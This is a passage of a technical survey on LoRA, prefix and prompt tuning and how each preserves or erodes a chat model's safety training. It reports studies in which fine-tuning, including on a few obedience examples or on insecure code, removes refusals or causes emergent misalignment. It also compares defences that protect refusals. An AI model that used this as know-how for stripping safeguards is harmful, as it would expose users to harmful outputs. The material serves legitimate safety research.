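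3. Compute how much of the update the merge keeps. If W is the matrix that receives the adapter and W′ is the stored result, the share is ‖W′ − W‖/‖BA‖. Check the cosine similarity between W′ − W and BA as well. Both should be close to 1, and if they aren't, keep the adapter separate or use merge-aware training.
4. Repeat all the tests on the merged file, in the software and with the settings that users will get. Some software also compresses the keys and values that the model keeps for earlier tokens. In *Alignment Collapse Under KV Cache Quantization* (2026), storing these at 6 bits cut Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct's score for following instructions from about 64% to 17%, with no change to the weights.
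5. Compare the answers prompt by prompt, and count the refusals that turned into compliance. New refusals elsewhere can otherwise hide them in the average.

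## Prefixes and prompts: forgetting without weight changes

A prefix avoids the merging errors that affect QLoRA, because its learned keys and values never enter the weight matrices. Removing the prefix restores the base model exactly. But users get the model with the prefix in place, and that model can lose trained-in behaviour even though no weight has changed.

### What a prefix does to attention

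Each attention head compares a token's query vector q with the keys of the tokens it can see, turns the scores into weights that sum to one, and uses these weights to average the tokens' values. Let h be the result without a prefix. He, Ma and colleagues (2021), in *Towards a Unified View of Parameter-Efficient Transfer Learning*, worked out what happens when a prefix adds learned keys kᵢ and values vᵢ:

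new output = (1 − λ)h + λΔh

λ = Σᵢ exp(q·kᵢ) / (Σᵢ exp(q·kᵢ) + Σⱼ exp(q·cⱼ))

The cⱼ are the keys of the ordinary tokens, and q includes the usual scaling. λ is the share of attention that goes to the prefix, and Δh is the average of the prefix values, weighted by the attention each one gets. Both depend on the input through q. Since Δh is always a mixture of the same few vectors, the prefix length limits it much as the rank limits a LoRA update.

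The prefix reduces the attention on every ordinary token by the same factor. If a head gives two tokens 60% and 40% of its attention and the prefix takes 25% of the total, the tokens get 45% and 30%, which is still a 3:2 ratio. Petrov, Torr and Bibi (2023), in *When Do Prompting and Prefix-Tuning Work?*, conclude that a prefix can't make a head attend to different content and can only shift the head's output in directions that the prefix values set.

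They showed this with a one-layer transformer that sorted digits into ascending order with 91% accuracy. Full fine-tuning taught it to sort in descending order with 85% accuracy, while a one-vector prefix scored 0%. The model had learned to attend to the smallest digits first, and the prefix could not reverse that.

A prefix can still strongly affect which skills a model uses. Petrov and colleagues trained another small model on four tasks without indicating which one to do, so it got each right about a quarter of the time. A prefix for sorting in ascending order raised accuracy on that task to 95% and cut the other three to 0%. Here the user wants the other tasks suppressed, but the same mechanism could suppress refusals in a chat model. Jiang and colleagues found something similar with LoRA, where models seemed to keep old skills but no longer activate them.

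These limits are less strict in deeper models. A prefix in one layer changes the inputs to the next, so it can change attention there, though less flexibly than new query and key weights can. With specially constructed weights, a single learned vector can produce any mapping from one input token to one output token. *On the Universality of Transformer Architectures* (2025) describes a later proof that prefixes can make a transformer approximate any continuous function, but notes that the proof doesn't show that training would find those prefixes. *Training-Free Universal Approximation by Prompting Random Transformers* (2026) adds that earlier proofs of this kind depend on particular weights, which ordinary training may never produce. *Understanding Prompt Tuning and In-Context Learning via Meta-Learning* (Genewein, Ruoss and colleagues, 2025) finds that no prompt is enough for some tasks,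 which require changes to the weights.

### Why a zero prefix is not the base model

Shrinking a LoRA update to zero gives back the base model, but shrinking a prefix to zero doesn't. Suppose a head sees two ordinary tokens, each with a score of 1, and one prefix vector whose key and value are both zero. The zero key has a score of 0, so

λ = e⁰/(e⁰ + 2e¹) = 1/6.44 = 15.5%

The zero value contributes nothing, so the head's output shrinks to 84.5% of its usual size. Ten zero vectors would take 65% of the attention. With 100 ordinary tokens instead of two, a single zero key would take only 0.4%, so the damage also depends on text length.

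No finite prefix reproduces the base model exactly, because every exponential is positive, so λ is always above zero. *A Categorical Atlas of Parameter-Efficient Fine-Tuning* (Li, Yang and colleagues, 2026) therefore classifies prefix tuning as a method that doesn't start at the base model. A key with a very negative score for one query would make λ tiny for that query, but the same key would score high for a query pointing the opposite way.

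EWC has a suitable anchor only when a user trains one prefix on several tasks in a row. It can then penalise changes from the previous task's prefix, which protects that task but not the base model's behaviour. EWC would also count swapping two prefix vectors, each with its own key and value, as a large change, even though the swap leaves every output unchanged.

Some designs restore the missing anchor. LLaMA-Adapter computes attention over its learned vectors separately and multiplies the result by a trainable gate g:

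new output = h + gΔh

The gate g starts at zero, so training starts from the base model, and a penalty on g pulls the model back toward that starting point. Only g learns at first, because the learned vectors have zero gradient until g moves, as with LoRA's two factors. *PrefixMemory-Tuning* (2025) also takes the prefix out of the attention calculation, so it no longer reduces the share of attention given to the text.

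### Losing refusals with the prefix in place

A model that starts out identical to the base model can still drift from it during training. *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety* (2023) compares these designs on Llama-2-7B-Chat. The table shows how often answers to harmful requests got the worst possible score from a GPT-4 judge.

| Training data | Before | LoRA | LLaMA-Adapter | Prefix |
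|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alpaca, ordinary instructions | 0.3% | 25.2% | 26.4% | 24.8% |
| 10 examples teaching total obedience | 0% | 67.3% | 13.9% | 0% |
| 100 harmful examples | 0.3% | 80.6% | 67.6% | 42.4% |

On ordinary instructions, the prefix did as much harm as LoRA. Full fine-tuning scored 16.1% at a batch size of 128 but 23.6% at the adapters' batch size of 16, so the choice of method made little difference. The prefix resisted the two deliberate attacks better, perhaps because it is harder to train or can change the model less. The comparison doesn't include performance on the new data, so the prefix may have learned less from the attacks.

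In *Efficiency vs. Alignment*, Taraghi, Pequignot and colleagues (2025) found that learned prompts harmed safety more than LoRA did. They trained four chat models on harmless conversations and measured the share of safe answers in 11 categories of harmful request. They tested P-Tuning and Prompt-Tuning, two relatives of prefix tuning that learn vectors only at the model's input. P-Tuning lowered average safety in all 11 categories, and Prompt-Tuning lowered it in seven. LoRA and IA³, which rescales some internal activations, each raised it in six. The study left out prefix tuning itself because the software didn't support it for some of the models.

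The largest drops occurred in Mistral, which gave safe answers only 55% of the time before training, while Llama 3 stayed fairly stable. Taraghi and colleagues suggest that learned prompts may bypass safeguards because they alter the input more directly, but did not test this. They kept the software's default settings for the prompt methods and recommend trying other starting values.

*Cartridges* (2025) trains a prefix to replace a long document, and the result depends heavily on the prefix's starting values. The model first writes questions and answers about short sections of the document. Training then uses forward KL to match the model's output with the prefix to its output with the relevant section in the prompt. On questions about medical records, accuracy was 29.9% when the prefix started from random vectors, 51.3% when it started from the keys and values of random real tokens, and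 55.3% when it started from the keys and values of the document's opening tokens. Li and Liang had already found that real words were better starting points than random vectors when training data was scarce.

*Cartridges* also provides the best evidence that a prefix can preserve unrelated abilities. As the prefix grew from 0.15 to 0.96 GB, accuracy on general knowledge questions fell only from 54.7% to 54.3%. With LoRA, it fell from 54.7% to 45.3% as the adapter grew from 0.15 to 1.06 GB. At about 0.6 GB, the prefix also beat LoRA by 4.5 points on a translation task based on the document, so its lower forgetting can't be explained by it having learned less. But multiple-choice knowledge questions are a narrow test. The base model was also the teacher, so the training targets already contained much of its usual behaviour. Training on ordinary demonstrations might cause more forgetting.

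Starting a prefix from a real system prompt also lets the user measure the model's refusals with that prompt before training. This gives a known starting point, although it differs from the base model without a prompt.

### Separate prompts for a sequence of tasks

Training one prefix on several tasks in a row can overwrite what it learned from the earlier ones. Most methods therefore freeze old prompts or learn to choose among several.

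**Progressive Prompts** trains a new prompt for each task and places it in front of the earlier ones, which stay frozen. For the third task, the model reads

[P₃, P₂, P₁, text]

and training changes only P₃. The new task can use what the earlier prompts contain. For a request from the first task, the user supplies only P₁, so the model behaves exactly as it did after learning that task. The input grows with every task, and the user has to know which task each request belongs to.

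Prompt pools choose automatically. The three best-known versions come from image classification, and each first runs the input through the frozen base model to obtain a summary vector s:

- **L2P** (Learning to Prompt) stores a pool of prompts, each with its own learned key, and uses the few whose keys have the highest cosine similarity to s. Different tasks can share a prompt, which allows reuse but also overwriting.
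- **DualPrompt** combines one prompt shared by all tasks with a separate prompt for each task, and attaches them at different layers. At test time, it picks the task prompt whose key is closest to s.
- **CODA-Prompt** builds a new prompt for each input as a weighted sum, P = Σₘ αₘPₘ, where each weight αₘ depends on how well s matches component m. New tasks add components, and the old ones stay frozen.

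**Null-space prompt tuning** keeps a shared prompt and restricts its updates, much as null-space projections restrict a LoRA update. The attention formula gives two conditions. Suppose an old input has query q and divides its prefix attention in proportions aᵢ. Its output stays the same if the changes to the prefix satisfy

q·Δkᵢ = 0 for every i, and Σᵢ aᵢΔvᵢ = 0

The first condition keeps λ and the proportions fixed, and the second keeps Δh fixed. For example, if old inputs divide their prefix attention 70/30 between two vectors, changing one coordinate of the two values by 3 and −7 respectively leaves Δh unchanged for those inputs, since 0.7 × 3 − 0.3 × 7 = 0. For a new input that divides its attention equally, Δh shifts by −2 in that coordinate.

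The method therefore works only if attention is distributed across the prefix differently for old and new inputs. In the prefixes that Petrov and colleagues examined, the proportions were almost the same for every input. If this is true of other prefixes, protecting old inputs from changes to the values would also prevent those changes from affecting new inputs, at least until the keys had changed enough to make the proportions differ.

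Zheng and colleagues compared the three pool methods with LoRA on image benchmarks while testing EWC-LoRA. The table shows average accuracy after the last task. ImageNet-A contains photographs that classifiers often get wrong, and DomainNet mixes photographs with sketches and other styles.

| Method | CIFAR-100 | DomainNet | ImageNet-R | ImageNet-A |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain LoRA | 83.0% | 69.8% | 64.9% | 40.0% |
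| L2P | 83.2% | 70.3% | 71.3% | 42.9% |
| DualPrompt | 81.5% | 68.3% | 68.2% | 45.5% |
| CODA-Prompt | 86.3% | 70.6% | 74.1% | 45.4% |
| InfLoRA | 86.3% | 71.0% | 74.4% | 50.8% |
| All tasks together | 92.8% | 76.8% | 81.7% | 65.0% |

CODA-Prompt nearly matched InfLoRA on three of the four benchmarks, while DualPrompt fell below unprotected LoRA on two. EWC-LoRA beat every pool method on every benchmark except ImageNet-R, where CODA-Prompt was ahead by about a point. Zheng and colleagues report stability and plasticity only for the LoRA methods, so it isn't clear whether the prompt methods lost accuracy by forgetting, by learning too little or by choosing the wrong prompt.

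### Choosing the wrong prompt

Choosing the wrong prompt can look like forgetting. Suppose the right prompt gives 90% accuracy and a wrong one gives 10%. If the system chooses correctly 80% of the time, overall accuracy is 0.8 × 90 + 0.2 × 10 = 74%, a 16-point loss even if every stored prompt is intact. Testing each task with its correct prompt supplied by hand separates the two causes.

Fleshman and colleagues measured this kind of error with LoRA adapters instead of prompts. They trained one adapter for each of 21 websites and used a text-embedding model to choose an adapter for each document. This model chose correctly 69 to 81% of the time, depending on the base model. The table shows perplexity on the second half of each document. The last column gives the results when the system had to use the best remaining adapter.

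| Base model | Correct adapter | Automatic choice | Correct adapter unavailable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Falcon-7B | 2.9 | 4.2 | 16.1 |
| Gemma-7B | 1.7 | 3.1 | 68.0 |
| Llama-2-7B | 1.8 | 2.4 | 15.2 |
| Mistral-7B | 1.4 | 1.9 | 28.2 |

Combining several adapters did not solve the problem. The top three adapters included the correct one at least 93% of the time, but averaging them raised Mistral's perplexity to 43.0 and Gemma's to 1,456. CODA-Prompt trains its components to work together, so it may not have this problem.

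For a chat model, the pool needs an option to use no prompt. Otherwise, a harmful request that resembles none of the tasks still gets the nearest task's prompt, which may weaken refusals. A minimum similarity score can route such requests to the unchanged base model. This doesn't help when someone phrases a harmful request to look like a task, so each prompt also has to preserve refusals.

### Constraints that carry over to prefixes

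The attention formula suggests a penalty to replace the one on weights. Adding the prefix shifts a head's output by

λ(Δh − h)

The length of this shift is at most λ(‖h‖ + max ‖vᵢ‖), so keeping λ small on old inputs protects them, provided the prefix values don't grow too large. With λ at 1% and all vectors of length 1, the output moves by at most 0.02. If the prefix values had length 100, it could move by about 1. A penalty on attention mass therefore needs to be combined with a limit on the length of the prefix values. This is a deduction from the formula and would need testing on refusals.

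Penalising the shift itself is more direct, since λ²‖Δh − h‖² accounts for both the attention and the values. This is an activation penalty for one head. Later layers receive shifted inputs, so the penalty there requires comparing activations from full passes with and without the prefix. The comparison should cover only the text tokens, because the prefix positions have no counterpart in the base model.

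Output penalties and replay work on prefixes without changes. A KL penalty is the best first choice because *Cartridges* shows that a prefix can learn well from a KL loss. To preserve refusals, the comparison texts should include short harmful requests. The prefix can take a larger share of attention in a short request than in a long document because there is less other text.

All these constraints require the prefix to have a large effect on the new task and a small one on old requests, and only the queries can make its effect differ between the two. If no penalty strength gives both enough learning and enough retention, a longer prefix may help. If it doesn't, it makes more sense to attach the prefix only to requests that need it, or to use LoRA.

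## Protecting safety training: direct comparisons of the methods

Refusal of harmful requests is hard to protect, whether the adapter is a prefix or a LoRA update, because ordinary training data contains no such requests.

Training on harmless data weakens refusals by very different amounts across studies. In *Few Tokens, Big Leverage* (Wang, Shi and colleagues, 2026), training an adapter for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct to sort news articles by topic raised the model's compliance with HarmBench, a set of harmful prompts, only from 7% to 8%. In *A Guardrail for Safety Preservation* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2025), training Llama-2-7B-Chat on grade-school math problems raised its share of unsafe answers from 2.4% to 8.8%. Another Llama-2 model, trained on the same kind of problems in *Unforgotten Safety* (Alssum, Itani and colleagues, 2025), complied with 66% of harmful requests.

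The last two results come from different tests and from models whose original safety training differed. Zhang and colleagues used Meta's released chat model. Alssum and colleagues used 10,000 examples to teach a Llama-2 model without safety training to refuse. Refusals learned from so few examples may be easier to lose.

### Emergent misalignment

Training on harmful data can make a model behave badly on subjects the data doesn't cover. In 2025, Betley and colleagues trained models to write code with hidden security flaws, and the models then gave harmful answers to unrelated questions, such as suggesting self-harm in reply to a question about everyday life. Researchers call this emergent misalignment. It could affect a company that unknowingly trains on flawed code or bad advice.

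Forgetting explains only part of the effect, since harmless fine-tuning causes much less of it. In *In-Training Defenses against Emergent Misalignment in Language Models*, Kaczér, Jørgenvåg and colleagues cite a further explanation from Soligo, Turner and colleagues (2026), who found that broad misbehaviour is easier to learn than narrow misbehaviour, takes a smaller weight update and is a more stable solution. If so, a uniform penalty on the size of ΔW could backfire by favouring broad misbehaviour over narrow.

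Kaczér and colleagues trained rank-32 LoRA adapters for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct on four harmful datasets. One contained insecure code, and the others contained subtly harmful legal, medical and security advice. Each adapter trained on 5,400 examples. The test of broad misbehaviour used eight open-ended questions in three formats, and another language model scored the answers for alignment and coherence. They compared these defences:

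- **KL penalty.** This compares the adapted and base models' predictions on the harmful training data itself.
- **LDIFS.** This penalises changes in activations, here at every fifth layer and on the same data.
- **Persona-vector steering.** A persona vector is the difference between the model's average activations when a prompt tells it to be evil and when a prompt tells it to be helpful. Training adds this vector to one layer's activations, so the weights have less reason to learn the trait themselves. The vector is absent when people use the model.
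- **Inoculation prompting.** This uses the same idea without touching activations. During training, the system prompt tells the model that it is evil, and afterwards the normal prompt returns.
- **Interleaved data.** This is replay with harmless instructions and answers, equal to 5% of the new data.

They tried three kinds of interleaved data. The first was a random sample, and the second paired random prompts with the original model's own answers. For the third, they selected examples with the highest score

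s = (L_mis − L_base)/(L_base + ε)

L_base is the base model's error on the answer, L_mis is the average error of several deliberately misaligned models, and ε is a small constant. An answer scores high when the base model predicts it well and the misaligned models do not. Many of the highest-scoring examples were refusals, and Kaczér and colleagues removed them because they made the trained model less coherent.

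The table shows results for the legal data. The third column gives the share of harmful answers to new legal questions. This share shows whether a defence lets the adapter learn its training data, even though the answers themselves are undesirable.

| Defence | Broad misbehaviour, 7B | Harmful legal answers, 7B | Incoherent answers, 7B | Broad misbehaviour, 32B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 25.29% | 22.73% | 22.67% | 40.83% |
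| KL penalty | 2.21% | 8.73% | 2.25% | 5.83% |
| LDIFS | 26.75% | 22.03% | 19.92% | – |
| Persona vector | 1.00% | 3.93% | 5.67% | 0.58% |
| Inoculation prompt | 16.46% | 18.07% | 13.63% | 4.50% |
| Random data | 2.33% | 21.20% | 19.97% | 3.21% |
| Model's own answers | 2.54% | 23.43% | 14.54% | 3.75% |
| Selected data | 0.79% | 21.73% | 15.02% | 4.01% |

Each figure comes from a single run. Elsewhere, the paper reports a different 7B KL result, 2.96%, for the same setting, so differences of about a point mean little.

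The KL penalty and persona vectors prevented broad misbehaviour partly by preventing learning, whereas interleaved data left learning almost intact. On the medical data, a weaker KL penalty (λ = 0.03) left learning unchanged, which allows a fairer comparison. This penalty reduced broad misbehaviour from 19.8% to 10.3%, while interleaving random data reduced it to 4.4% and interleaving selected data reduced it to 1.5%.

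Selection helped less in the larger model. Averaged over the four datasets, broad misbehaviour in the 32B model was 4.5% with selected data, 5.2% with random data and 5.1% with the model's own answers. But only 1.8% of responses were incoherent when the model's own answers were interleaved, compared with 7.7% for selected data. Using the model's own answers is also simpler, because it doesn't require training misaligned models to score the examples. Raising their share from 5% to 20% lowered broad misbehaviour on the legal data from 3.75% to 0.18%.

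The LDIFS results are weak evidence about activation penalties in general. Kaczér and colleagues tried strengths from 0.01 to 1 and reported results for the strongest, but even that did not affect how well the model learned the harmful data. Over the same range, the KL penalty cut harmful answers on the code task from 52.5% to 5.7%. The LDIFS penalty was probably too weak to have an effect, and a fair test would increase it until it began to impair learning.

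The broad questions were not harmful requests either, so these experiments don't show whether the adapters still refused.

### What the defences cost on harmless tasks

Kaczér and colleagues also tested whether each defence interferes with legitimate training. In one task, the model had to simplify arithmetic in which the operators had new meanings. If + and × swap meanings, for example, 4 + 2 equals 8. Plain LoRA solved 30 to 38% of these problems, depending on the version, while KL with λ = 0.1 solved 0 to 1%. The other defences did about as well as plain LoRA.

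KL did not prevent the model from learning to answer questions in Faroese, a language with about 70,000 speakers. Accuracy rose from 0% to 41.6% with plain LoRA and to 44.6% with KL. The answers are short passages copied from a text, so the base model probably already gave the right words some probability. The base model is nearly certain about ordinary arithmetic, so it gives the new meanings very low probability.

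Still, complete failure on the arithmetic is surprising, because λ = 0.1 should leave even very unlikely tokens learnable if the KL penalty and the task loss are both averaged per token. The software may have summed the KL over the tokens but averaged the task loss, which would make the penalty many times stronger than if both were averaged. This is worth checking when an adapter learns nothing under a weak KL penalty.

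Persona vectors failed with reinforcement learning. Over three runs, GRPO raised the mathematics accuracy of Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct from 66% to 91%. With the persona vector at the strength used in the main comparison, accuracy fell to 38%, probably because the model has to write its own training answers while the vector distorts its activations. Interleaved data and inoculation prompting did not lower the final accuracy, and KL lowered it by only 3 points.

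### When training resumes without the penalty

Protection during one training run may not last through the next. According to Kaczér and colleagues, Soligo and colleagues found that after KL-penalised training, a little further training without the penalty was enough for misbehaviour to spread beyond the narrow task. This fits their finding that the broad solution is easier to learn than the narrow one.

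This is a serious objection for anyone who updates an adapter repeatedly. They have to apply the penalty in every later stage and rerun the safety tests after each one, even when the new data looks harmless. It is unclear whether interleaved data gives longer-lasting protection, because Kaczér and colleagues tested each defence in a single stage of training.

### Continual learning methods on refusals

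Alssum and colleagues compared six continual learning methods on harmful requests. After teaching Llama-2-7B to refuse them, they trained rank-8 LoRA adapters on mathematics, film-review sentiment or Python code. They measured the attack rate, the share of harmful requests that got an unsafe answer, averaged over three test sets.

Three methods used stored safety examples, equal to 5% of the new data:

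- **Dark Experience Replay (DER)** stores harmful requests with the safety-trained model's raw token scores and penalises the squared change in those scores. It is an output penalty on prompts that elicit refusals. It is slightly stricter than KL, because adding the same amount to every score incurs a penalty without changing any probability.
- **A-GEM** computes one gradient g for the new task and another, gₛ, for the stored examples. If they conflict, so that g·gₛ is negative, it replaces g with g − (g·gₛ/‖gₛ‖²)gₛ, which removes the conflicting part.
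- **Refresh Learning** replays the stored refusals and adds a small unlearning step before each update.

The other three were EWC, MagMax and a version of Learning without Forgetting. MagMax merges the safety and task updates after training, keeping the larger change to each weight. Despite its name, the version of Learning without Forgetting matched the last layer's activations on the new task's text, so it was an activation penalty rather than output distillation.

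Each cell shows the attack rate followed by task accuracy. In the last column, a tenth of the mathematics data consisted of harmful requests with harmful answers.

| Method | Mathematics | Sentiment | Code | Mathematics, 10% harmful |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain LoRA | 66.0% / 24.8% | 6.2% / 95.4% | 46.4% / 20.7% | 76.7% / 22.4% |
| DER | 0.5% / 22.0% | 0.7% / 94.4% | 0.5% / 18.9% | 2.3% / 20.8% |
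| Refresh Learning | 0.2% / 22.0% | 0.2% / 87.3% | 0.0% / 20.1% | – |
| A-GEM | 0.9% / 22.6% | 1.6% / 95.4% | 0.4% / 20.7% | 16.6% / 20.6% |
| Activation matching | 2.7% / 20.4% | 2.1% / 94.5% | 4.3% / 18.9% | 2.7% / 20.4% |
| MagMax | 16.0% / 22.8% | 2.2% / 90.4% | 9.3% / 14.6% | – |
| EWC | 44.8% / 23.8% | 1.6% / 92.2% | 8.7% / 8.5% | – |

On harmless data, the three methods that store safety examples ranked highest, followed by activation matching, MagMax and EWC. DER was the most dependable when the data contained harmful examples. Its attack rate on mathematics was only 4.8% even when harmful examples made up 30% of the data. It also had the best balance of safety and accuracy on Mistral-7B and Gemma-2B.

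Methods that use safety examples throughout training did better in the comparison. EWC uses them only to compute its importance weights, and a refusal the model already gives confidently adds almost nothing to those. EWC's poor score on code also suggests that its penalty limited changes to parameters the new task needed.

Activation matching did better than one would expect, given that it matched activations on mathematics problems, which contain no harmful requests. Matching the last layer seems to have limited changes on other inputs too, although it gave the lowest mathematics accuracy. Its results with 10% harmful data look doubtful because the attack rate and accuracy on both mathematics and sentiment are identical to those for harmless data. Someone may have copied them by mistake. With 20% harmful data, its attack rate was 55.6%.

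DER needs few stored examples to protect safety training. Reducing them from 250 to 50 raised the attack rate on the partly harmful mathematics data only from 2.3% to 3.5%. Even a user without the original safety data could collect 50 examples.

DER's drawback is excessive refusal. After training on the partly harmful data, DER models refused 9 to 16% of harmless prompts that look harmful, compared with about 1% for plain LoRA and 1 to 3% for activation matching. Alssum and colleagues give no figure for the model before fine-tuning, so DER may have only preserved an existing tendency to refuse such prompts. If DER instead increased this tendency, an obvious remedy to try would be storing some harmless prompts of this kind with the base model's helpful answers.

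### Choosing training examples by their gradients

A second comparison, which used only harmless data, produced a different ranking of the methods. In *Continual Safety Alignment via Gradient-Based Sample Selection*, Bach, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) trained rank-32 LoRA adapters for three chat models on general instructions, mathematics, medical questions and reading comprehension, in that order. They averaged the attack rate over the four stages and three runs.

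Their own method changes the training data, not the loss. For each batch, it drops examples with unusually high or low error, then trains on the 20% of the batch whose gradient sizes are closest to the median of the remaining examples. The idea is that training on an example with a large gradient pushes the model to behave very differently from how it was taught to, which may undo safety training.

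| Method | Qwen2.5-7B | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen3-4B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain LoRA | 36.7% | 44.2% | 16.6% |
| Random fifth of the data | 31.1% | 31.9% | 11.8% |
| KL penalty | 33.5% | 43.6% | 17.8% |
| EWC | 17.4% | 40.2% | 14.1% |
| O-LoRA | 16.5% | 23.3% | 6.8% |
| Median-gradient fifth | 10.2% | 18.3% | 6.0% |

The random fifth shows that part of the benefit comes from training on less data, but selecting examples clearly adds to it. Average task accuracy was similar to plain LoRA's on Llama and higher on both Qwen models. Limiting the size of each gradient instead of removing examples barely helped on Qwen2.5-7B, where the attack rate was 31.2%.

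It is less certain that large gradients mark examples dangerous for safety. Bach and colleagues found that the examples with large gradients were mostly tasks with very short answers, which clash with a chat model's wordy style. Filtering them out could discard what a company wants to teach, such as one-word labels. Choosing the examples with the smallest gradients was safer still, with attack rates of 3.0 to 13.3%, but lowered task accuracy by 0.8 to 1.9 points. The selection also requires 51% more computation.

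The KL penalty did almost nothing to protect safety training here, although it worked well against emergent misalignment. The difference may come from the training data. Harmful legal advice contains the behaviour that spreads, so a KL penalty on that text opposes it directly. Reading-comprehension exercises contain nothing like a refusal, so a penalty on them may do little to preserve refusals. Like LDIFS, the penalty may also have been too weak, since it didn't lower average task accuracy by more than a fraction of a point on any model.

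### Constraints aimed at safety itself

Some methods try to protect only what safety depends on, in the hope of leaving more room for the new task.

**AlignGuard-LoRA** does this with Fisher information. Das, Borah and colleagues (2025), in *Alignment-Preserving Fine-Tuning via Fisher-Guided Decomposition and Riemannian-Geodesic Collision Regularization*, split the update into a part ΔW_A along the directions with the highest Fisher values and a remainder ΔW_T. The main penalty is

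λ_A‖F^½ΔW_A‖²

Other terms limit the remainder and discourage the two parts from changing the same weights. On DriftCheck, a set of 5,000 safe and 5,000 unsafe prompts that Das and colleagues compiled themselves, the method reduced the loss of safety by up to 50% compared with ordinary fine-tuning. They tested only one model, a version of Llama 3.

The method treats the leading directions of F as critical for safety, but it computes F from the new task's loss. The new task is sensitive to changes along those directions, but they may have little to do with refusals. Das and colleagues provide some evidence of a link, reporting that even small updates along them reduced refusals. Computing F from the model's refusals would be more direct.

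**GuardSpace** is a hard projection that uses harmful prompts to choose the protected directions. Zhang and colleagues run 520 such prompts through the model, collect each layer's inputs as the columns of X, and compute C = XXᵀ. The projection matrix P keeps only the directions in which C is zero, where the harmful prompts' inputs have no component, and the adapter's contribution becomes BAP. GuardSpace initializes the adapter from the parts of the original weights that matter least for these prompts and subtracts this starting contribution from the frozen weights, so the model initially behaves as before.

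When 10% of the examples in the mathematics data were harmful, plain LoRA raised Llama-2-7B-Chat's share of unsafe answers from 2.4% to 56.0%. GuardSpace limited it to 3.6% and achieved higher mathematics accuracy (28.0% versus 23.8%). Nearly all the protection came from the projection. Removing it raised the share of unsafe answers to 52.0%, while replacing the special starting values with ordinary ones raised it only to 5.2%. When the mathematics data was entirely harmless, the share of unsafe answers was 2.8% with GuardSpace and 8.8% with plain LoRA.

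The guarantee requires directions that harmful prompts leave unused, and there may be hardly any. If each prompt has 20 tokens, 520 prompts give 10,400 input vectors for a layer with perhaps 4,096 dimensions. Almost every direction will then have some activity, so the method has to treat small values as zero, and the cutoff determines how much fine-tuning can still change the layer's response to harmful prompts. The prompts also have to represent harmful requests in general. The share of unsafe answers was 24.8% with 120 prompts and levelled off at 4 to 6% with more than about 220. Three different prompt collections worked similarly well.

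**PACT** applies a KL penalty to only 50 tokens. To find them, Wang and colleagues had the safety-trained model answer harmful questions and looked for tokens to which it gave much more probability than the pretrained model did. These tokens include "I", "cannot" and "but". Raising their scores in the pretrained Qwen2.5-7B cut its attack rate from 33.5% to 0.5%, while raising the scores of random tokens had no such effect.

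During training, the reference distribution over these tokens is

p_ref(v)w(v)/Σᵤ p_ref(u)w(u)

where w is larger for tokens that safety training raised more. The adapted model's own probabilities carry no such weights, so the penalty isn't zero even for an unchanged model. If the reference gives two tokens equal probability and their weights are 3 and 1, the target is 75% and 25%. PACT therefore pushes the model toward refusal-related tokens as well as preserving its existing behaviour.

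A second change deals with harmful training examples. Given a harmful request and the start of a harmful answer, the safety-trained model may become less likely to refuse, which makes it a poor reference. Wang and colleagues therefore mix in the predictions it makes when given the answer so far without the request, mainly for the first part of the answer.

They added the components one at a time while training Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct to sort news articles, with 10% harmful data:

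| Penalty | Task accuracy | HarmBench attack rate |
|---|---|---|
| None | 89.9% | 95.0% |
| KL on the whole vocabulary | 89.3% | 73.0% |
| KL on 50 safety tokens | 88.5% | 69.0% |
| With weights | 89.2% | 51.5% |
| With predictions that ignore the request | 88.7% | 10.5% |
| Full method | 89.1% | 13.5% |

Restricting KL to safety tokens, the idea behind the method, accounts for only 4 points of the improvement, while changing the reference accounts for 41. Changing the reference might also help an ordinary KL penalty, but Wang and colleagues don't report that combination. The method also assumes that a fixed list of tokens captures refusal, although a model can refuse in other words or other languages. Finding the tokens requires the pretrained version of the model, which some developers don't release.

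In tests, PACT and GuardSpace helped most when the data contained harmful examples. On the harmless news data, compared with plain LoRA, PACT reduced the HarmBench attack rate from 8% to 6% and lowered task accuracy by 2.3 points. Someone with carefully checked data may need much less protection than the results on harmful data suggest.

### Adding safety through LoRA

LoRA can also add refusals to a model that lacks them. Developers often train a model to reason first and to refuse harmful requests afterwards, and the second stage tends to damage reasoning. Xue and Mirzasoleiman (2025), in *LoRA is All You Need for Safety Alignment of Reasoning LLMs*, trained three DeepSeek-R1 distilled models, with 7, 8 and 14 billion parameters, on harmful requests paired with refusals. LoRA made the models about as safe as full fine-tuning did. It also kept their performance in mathematics, science and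 programming close to the original level, while full fine-tuning lowered it.

Rank-1 adapters were enough, and in the 14-billion-parameter model, adapting a single matrix in each feedforward block worked as well as adapting the whole block. Adapting only the middle 16 of its 48 layers came close to adapting all of them. Xue and Mirzasoleiman compared the best trade-offs among checkpoints from all training epochs, so the results don't depend on when training stopped.

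They explain it with a linear model in which the old ability and the new behaviour use inputs at right angles to each other. Full fine-tuning learns the new behaviour and erases the old ability. With LoRA, provided the rank r is at least the rank r_s that the new behaviour needs, the loss on the old ability is at most about

C(r − r_s)/D

Here C is the loss if the old ability disappears completely, and D is the old ability's intrinsic dimension, roughly the number of directions it is spread across. If r is 4 higher than necessary and D is 100, the loss is at most 4% of C. If D is 5, the limit is 80%. Low rank therefore protects the old ability best when that ability is complex and the new behaviour is simple. Refusal seems to be simple in this sense, because earlier research found that one or a few directions in a model's activations largely control it.

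The same recipe failed on Qwen2-1.5B-Instruct, an ordinary chat model, where LoRA gave no good balance between safety and language-understanding tasks. Xue and Mirzasoleiman suggest that following instructions is less complex than reasoning and so has a lower D. However, they did not measure D for either ability, and the model was much smaller than the other three, so size could be the reason. It therefore makes sense to retest a chat model's instruction following after repairing its refusals with a small second adapter.
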